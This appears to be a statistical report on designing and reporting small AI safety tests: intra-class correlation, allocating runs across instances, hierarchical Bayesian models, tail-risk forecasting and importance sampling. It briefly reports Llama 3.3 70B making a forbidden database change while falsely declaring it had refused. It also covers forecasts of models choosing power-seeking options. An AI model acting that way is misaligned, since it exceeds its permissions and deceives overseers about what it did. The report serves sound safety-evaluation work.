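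It can be unclear whether a published result is a count of failures or of affected instances. Kaur discusses a test in which Anthropic's early model Claude 2 answered each of 328 prompts five times. Anthropic reported that for four prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33 to 3.09%), the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive individual answers, and the number of harmful answers is unknown. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.2 to 1.2%.

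### A rate that all instances share

Differences between instances tend to average out over a large deployment, but uncertainty about a failure rate that all instances share, such as one caused by a flaw in the model's weights, does not.

Suppose a company plans 10,000 runs, each in a different instance. In one case, it knows that half the instances have no risk and half have a 2% failure rate. It can expect 100 failures, with a standard deviation of about 10. In the other case, every instance has the same failure rate, which the company considers equally likely to be zero or 2%. The expected number of failures is still 100, but the company will have either none or about 200.

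If q is the unknown shared rate, the variance of the observed rate over N runs is

Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/N

Only the second part shrinks as N grows. In the example, even with ten million runs, Var(q) would still correspond to a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is as large as the expected rate.

Test runs before release can reduce this uncertainty. Sixty runs would all be clean if the shared rate were zero, and would all be clean 30% of the time if it were 2%. Sixty clean runs would therefore lower the probability of the 2% rate from 50% to 23%, and 300 clean runs would lower it to about 0.2%. Runs after release would also reveal the rate, but only by causing the failures the company wanted to avoid. In the version where half the instances are known to be risky, 60 clean runs on randomly drawn instances would not change the forecast of 100 failures.

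Some shared errors remain however long the testing goes on. If all n runs in a test belong to one correlated group, the number needed to match n₀ independent runs is

n = n₀(1 − ICC) / (1 − n₀ × ICC)

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this relationship for people's comparisons of AI answers, although the correlation in its own data was negligible. With an ICC of 0.01, matching 50 independent runs takes 99 correlated runs, matching 90 takes 891, and no number of runs can match 100.

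A flawed scoring method creates this kind of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when an AI model scores the answers, more test questions cannot remove that judge's bias for or against a system. Adding judges can reduce the bias if their biases differ. Asking the same judge again helps little. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

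In one of Khurdi's tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while declaring that it had refused. Khurdi found the changes by checking the database. Anyone who relied on the model's declarations would have scored those 12 runs as safe, and more runs would not have corrected the error.

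## How should a small AI test be designed and reported?

A tester who can do 60 runs has to decide how many instances to spread them over. Suppose the tester draws the instances at random from everything people will use the system for, and no run fails. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate for three ways of dividing the runs.

| Design | If all instances have the same rate | If the ICC is 0.2 | Whatever the differences |
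|---|---|---|---|
| 60 instances, 1 run each | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 20 instances, 3 runs each | 4.9% | 5.9% | 13.9% |
| 6 instances, 10 runs each | 4.9% | 9.0% | 39.3% |

The last column uses the bound that depends only on the number of instances, and the column for an ICC of 0.2 assumes a beta distribution. Only the design with one run per instance gives the same bound no matter how much failure rates differ between instances.

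If extra instances are free, the tester should run each one once. This gives the most precise estimate of the average when some runs fail. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

### When instances are expensive to set up

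New instances usually do cost something, because someone has to build the environment and write the code that checks for failures. Suppose it costs C to set up an instance and c to run it once. With m runs per instance, J instances cost J(C + mc), and the variance of the estimated failure rate is proportional to [ICC + (1 − ICC)/m]/J. For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(C + mc) × [ICC + (1 − ICC)/m]

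which is smallest when

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ICC)/ICC]

Zhou and colleagues give the same rule in different notation. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) traces such rules to earlier work on search engines that used generalizability theory, a method for estimating how much each source of variation contributes to the variance in test scores.

If setting up an instance costs as much as ten runs and the ICC is 0.3, the rule gives 4.8, or about five runs per instance. The table shows what a tester could get for the cost of 300 runs.

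| Runs per instance | Instances | Total runs | Independent runs they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 38 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 45 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 41 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 30 |

The exact number of runs per problem matters little near the best value. For the programming problems of Zhou and colleagues, five runs per problem would be best if adding a problem used as much of the budget as 88 runs. Keeping five runs would widen the interval by only 1.3% if a new problem actually used ten times that much, and by 9% if it used a tenth as much.

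A bad guess at the ICC matters more. A tester who assumes an ICC of 0.01 for a rare harm would conclude that 31 runs per instance is best, but if the ICC is really 0.3, 31 runs give about twice the variance of five. Using five runs when 31 would be best is nearly as wasteful, but it is safer if the test finds no failures. In that case, 20 instances with five runs each guarantee a bound of 13.9%, while the same budget spent on seven instances with 31 runs each guarantees only 35%.

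### What repeated runs are for

Repeats are still worth running if the tester wants to know how much failure rates differ. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat runs on their problems, because even unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. They used two or three runs on half of the problems to predict the ICC on the other half, and were off by about 0.1 on average. Using all five runs barely reduced the error.

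Mustahsan and colleagues needed more runs for their ICC estimates to stabilize: 8 to 16 on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning. This may be partly because their hardest set had only 26 questions.

Knowing the spread also helps people decide what to do about failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that people can fix the tasks an agent always fails on or keep the agent away from them, but can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers run every task five times to tell these cases apart.

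A tester can find out how much results vary between runs by repeating only some of the tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a plan to run 880 coding tasks five times each, when the budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the five runs of a task always agreed, one run per task would give exactly the same score as the full plan, but the tester couldn't know that they agreed without repeating some tasks. The 220 repeats show how often runs disagree. On recorded results for 16 model configurations, this design usually gave a narrower interval than 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The interval applies only to the score on those 880 tasks, not to performance on new ones.

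After a few failures, the most informative runs to repeat are the ones that failed. Suppose three of 60 instances fail, and the tester runs those three another ten times each. If every instance had a 5% failure rate, one or two of the 30 new runs would fail. If 12 fail instead, the formula for the chance of a second failure gives a rough ICC:

(0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.37

Three instances are too few for a precise figure, but the result casts serious doubt on the assumption that all instances fail at the same rate. The tester should leave the 30 new runs out of the estimate of the average rate, because they come from instances chosen for having failed.

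If the aim is instead to compare two systems on one particular task, repeated runs are the only source of information. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that on their flight-delay task it would take about 21 runs of each version to detect the effect of a model upgrade, and 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell their agents apart.

### Hierarchical models

Suppose a tester runs 20 instances five times each, 10% of all runs fail, and one instance fails twice. That instance's own results suggest a failure rate of 40%, but this estimate is based on only five runs. The overall rate of 10% is based on 100 runs but doesn't account for differences between instances. A hierarchical model combines the two estimates, a method called partial pooling.

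The beta-binomial model is a simple example. The results of all the instances are used to estimate the average and spread of the failure rates, and the estimate for one instance is then

w × (its own share of failures) + (1 − w) × (the overall average)

where w comes from the earlier formula for the average of several dives:

w = m × ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

With five runs and an ICC of 0.2, w is 0.56. The estimated failure rate is 27% for the instance that failed twice and 4.4% for an instance that never failed. Each instance's estimate would equal the overall average if the ICC were zero, and its own observed failure rate if the ICC were 1.

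HiBayES, the software that Luettgau and colleagues developed at the UK AI Security Institute, fits models like this. It works with log odds instead of a beta distribution and can handle several levels at once, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. Because it is Bayesian, the user supplies a prior probability distribution for each unknown quantity before seeing the data, and the software updates these distributions using the results. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where standard methods that rely on large samples can mislead.

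One HiBayES example uses 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two areas, with an interval wide enough to cover both. The number of questions in each area no longer determines the overall score, but both areas count equally. A tester who wants the average rate in use still has to weight each area by how much people use it.

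Keller and colleagues recommend a related method in their February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3. They tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which also give each question its own difficulty. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. For generalized accuracy, the simple average of the scores with its usual interval is valid, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. Their method requires more assumptions, although testers can check some of them.

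Statistical models can also show differences that an average hides. NIST found that a group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. The AI models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Repeating runs would therefore be less useful for the table questions. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models, so people's judgement of which instances are risky may be unreliable.

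A model of the spread can also predict results over many more runs. If a system succeeds at a task in all five runs, treating its observed success rate as its true rate implies that it would also succeed 60 times in a row. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead fitted one or more beta distributions to five runs per task and used them to predict two measures of success over 60 attempts, including the chance that all 60 would succeed. This reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on one set of 30 mathematics problems, and from 13.7 to 1.4 points on 3,600 science questions.

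Small tests remain imprecise even with this method. With 30 tasks and five runs each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues also found that direct estimates were better once a tester had made as many runs as the prediction covered.

### When the answer comes from the prior

Hierarchical models use the distribution of failures among instances to estimate how much failure rates vary between them. A test with no failures, or with one run per instance, provides almost no information about that variation.

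Suppose the average failure rate is 1%, and the tester thinks it equally likely that all instances have the same rate or that 1% of them always fail and the rest never do. If the tester runs 60 instances once each, the chance of seeing no failures is 55% in both cases, so the result doesn't help tell them apart. If the tester runs 20 instances three times each, the chance is 55% if the rates are equal and 82% if they are all-or-nothing. A test with no failures would then raise the probability of the all-or-nothing case only from 50% to 60%, even though these two cases are the extremes of how much instances can vary.

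The conclusion then depends largely on how much the tester assumes instances differ. Assuming larger differences, meaning a higher ICC, makes the population's failure rate more uncertain but lowers the estimated rate for an instance that has had only clean runs. With ten clean runs on each of six instances, raising the assumed ICC from 0 to 0.2 nearly doubles the upper bound for the population, from 4.9% to 9.0%. If the average rate is 1%, the estimated rate for an instance with ten clean runs is 1% when the ICC is 0, but only 0.3% when the ICC is 0.2.

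A prior that works well in one study can be a poor choice in another. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between subject areas is below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two areas differed by about 1.8, but the prior did no harm because thousands of answers outweighed it. In a clean test of 60 runs, the same prior would amount to assuming that all instances are nearly alike.

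Luettgau and colleagues argue that a prior at least makes assumptions visible, so that others can criticise them. They also advise simulating data from the prior to see whether the results are plausible. For a clean test, a tester can also repeat the calculation with several spreads, as in the table of 60 runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees about dangerous capabilities in agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

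### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer. They then used the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict the highest in a much larger sample.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. This pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

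For example, suppose that the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. The straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

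In most of their tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in a comparison that used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. But the average error in the main tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

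They also tried the method on 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. These are closer to deployment instances. They used the method to predict how likely the model was to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, under the worst prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 for questions where no prompt in the small sample had pushed the probability above 50%. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to an agent working on a long task.

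The forecasts depend on just ten queries, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample.

Later work has a similar limitation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) made reliable forecasts after randomly dividing 7,725 queries into 30% for testing and 70% for simulated use. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so both parts probably contained versions of nearly every request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the method beyond language models and also split its tasks at random. These random splits don't show how well a forecast would work for a new kind of request.

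### Sampling where failures concentrate

Testers can also save runs through importance sampling, which means testing risky inputs more often than they occur in use and giving failures on them less weight to correct for this. If an input makes up a share P of use and a share Q of the test, each failure on it counts as P/Q failures.

Suppose 1% of inputs fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who makes 1,000 ordinary runs can expect only one failure, and the standard error of the estimated rate is about 100% of the rate. If half the runs use the risky inputs, the tester can expect about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The weighted failures add up to one in 1,000 runs, which is the correct rate, and the standard error falls to about 14% of the rate.

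Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this method on school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (five nines means 99.999% reliability). They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing the names and numbers. Each of three small models answered a version several times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

Failures were often concentrated in a few versions of a problem. In one juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. To find such patterns, Kim and colleagues ran a sample, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and used those more often in the next sample. They did this ten times. They also drew 10 to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution, in case the search had missed other failures.

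In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to get an equally narrow interval. Most gains were far smaller, and one combination of model and problem showed almost none. The method helps most when failures are concentrated, and majority voting concentrated them further by removing occasional errors. The 156-fold gain was for a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, the same model on the same problem needed almost as many runs as with ordinary sampling.

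The search also has to find some failures. If a sample has none, the next one uses the same distribution, so the method doesn't help a tester who has seen no failures. Kim and colleagues left out combinations that failed too rarely to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe this problem for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For the rarest, searches often find no input that causes the event, so the estimate falls to zero. Parulekar and Liu propose searching through the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, instead of through texts. On very small models, this often gave better estimates than the best earlier method when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. When underestimates counted as much worse, the earlier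 method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. Outside testers would find the activation search hard to use because they usually can't see a model's activations.

Importance sampling also requires knowing how common each input is in real use. Kim and colleagues knew this because they had made every version equally likely. Someone testing an agent might have only a rough idea of how often users give the agent a misleading file or access to a payment system. If the tester assumes a risky situation is half as common as it is, its contribution to the estimated failure rate will also be half what it should be.

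The most serious objection to both forecasting and targeted sampling is that they cannot account for kinds of instances the tester never considered. If such instances make up 2% of use and fail 5% of the time, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A forecast of one failure in 100,000 could then be accurate for everything else and still be about a hundred times too low overall. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) similarly argue in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more runs of an ordinary test cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

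A sensible compromise is to split the trials between randomly drawn instances, to estimate the average failure rate, and a separate search for dangerous ones. Any failure found in the search shows that the system can fail in that way. Without correct weights, though, the number of failures found doesn't show how common they are in use.

### What to report

A reader who learns only that "60 runs had no failures" cannot tell whether the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9% or 39.3%. The table uses invented details to show what a report of a test with 20 instances and no failures could include.

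| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Customers' requests to the support agent in October 2026 |
| Choice of instances | 20 requests drawn at random |
| Number of runs | 3 per instance, 60 in total, with the database reset each time |
| Failures | None, according to a check of the database after each run |
| Upper bound | 13.9% for the average failure rate at 95% confidence, calculated from the number of instances |
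| Assumed spread | None for the 13.9%; with an ICC of 0.2 and a beta distribution, the bound would be 5.9% |
| Not covered | Hostile users, and requests in languages the agent did not support in October |

The report should also state whether the result applies only to these 20 requests or to all similar ones. For the 20 requests alone, the tester could use all 60 runs and report a bound of 4.9%. The report should name the agent software as well as the model, since Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that results depended on the combination of the two.

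When some runs fail, the number of failures in each instance is more useful than the total, because readers can calculate the spread from it. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the average, the variance between and within problems, and the ICC. They calculate intervals by resampling whole problems, which keeps repeated runs of a problem together. The Princeton researchers want reports to include how much each task's results vary between runs, how severe the failures are, and full transcripts. They also say nobody should present a single run as proof of reliability. That is right for an individual task, but single runs of many randomly chosen tasks can give a good estimate of the average.

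Official guidance covers only some of this. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) asks testers to define what they are measuring, list what they have left out, and balance the number of test items and runs against the budget. But it mainly covers capability tests, and leaves out agent evaluations, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. All of these matter for estimating how often an agent will do serious harm.
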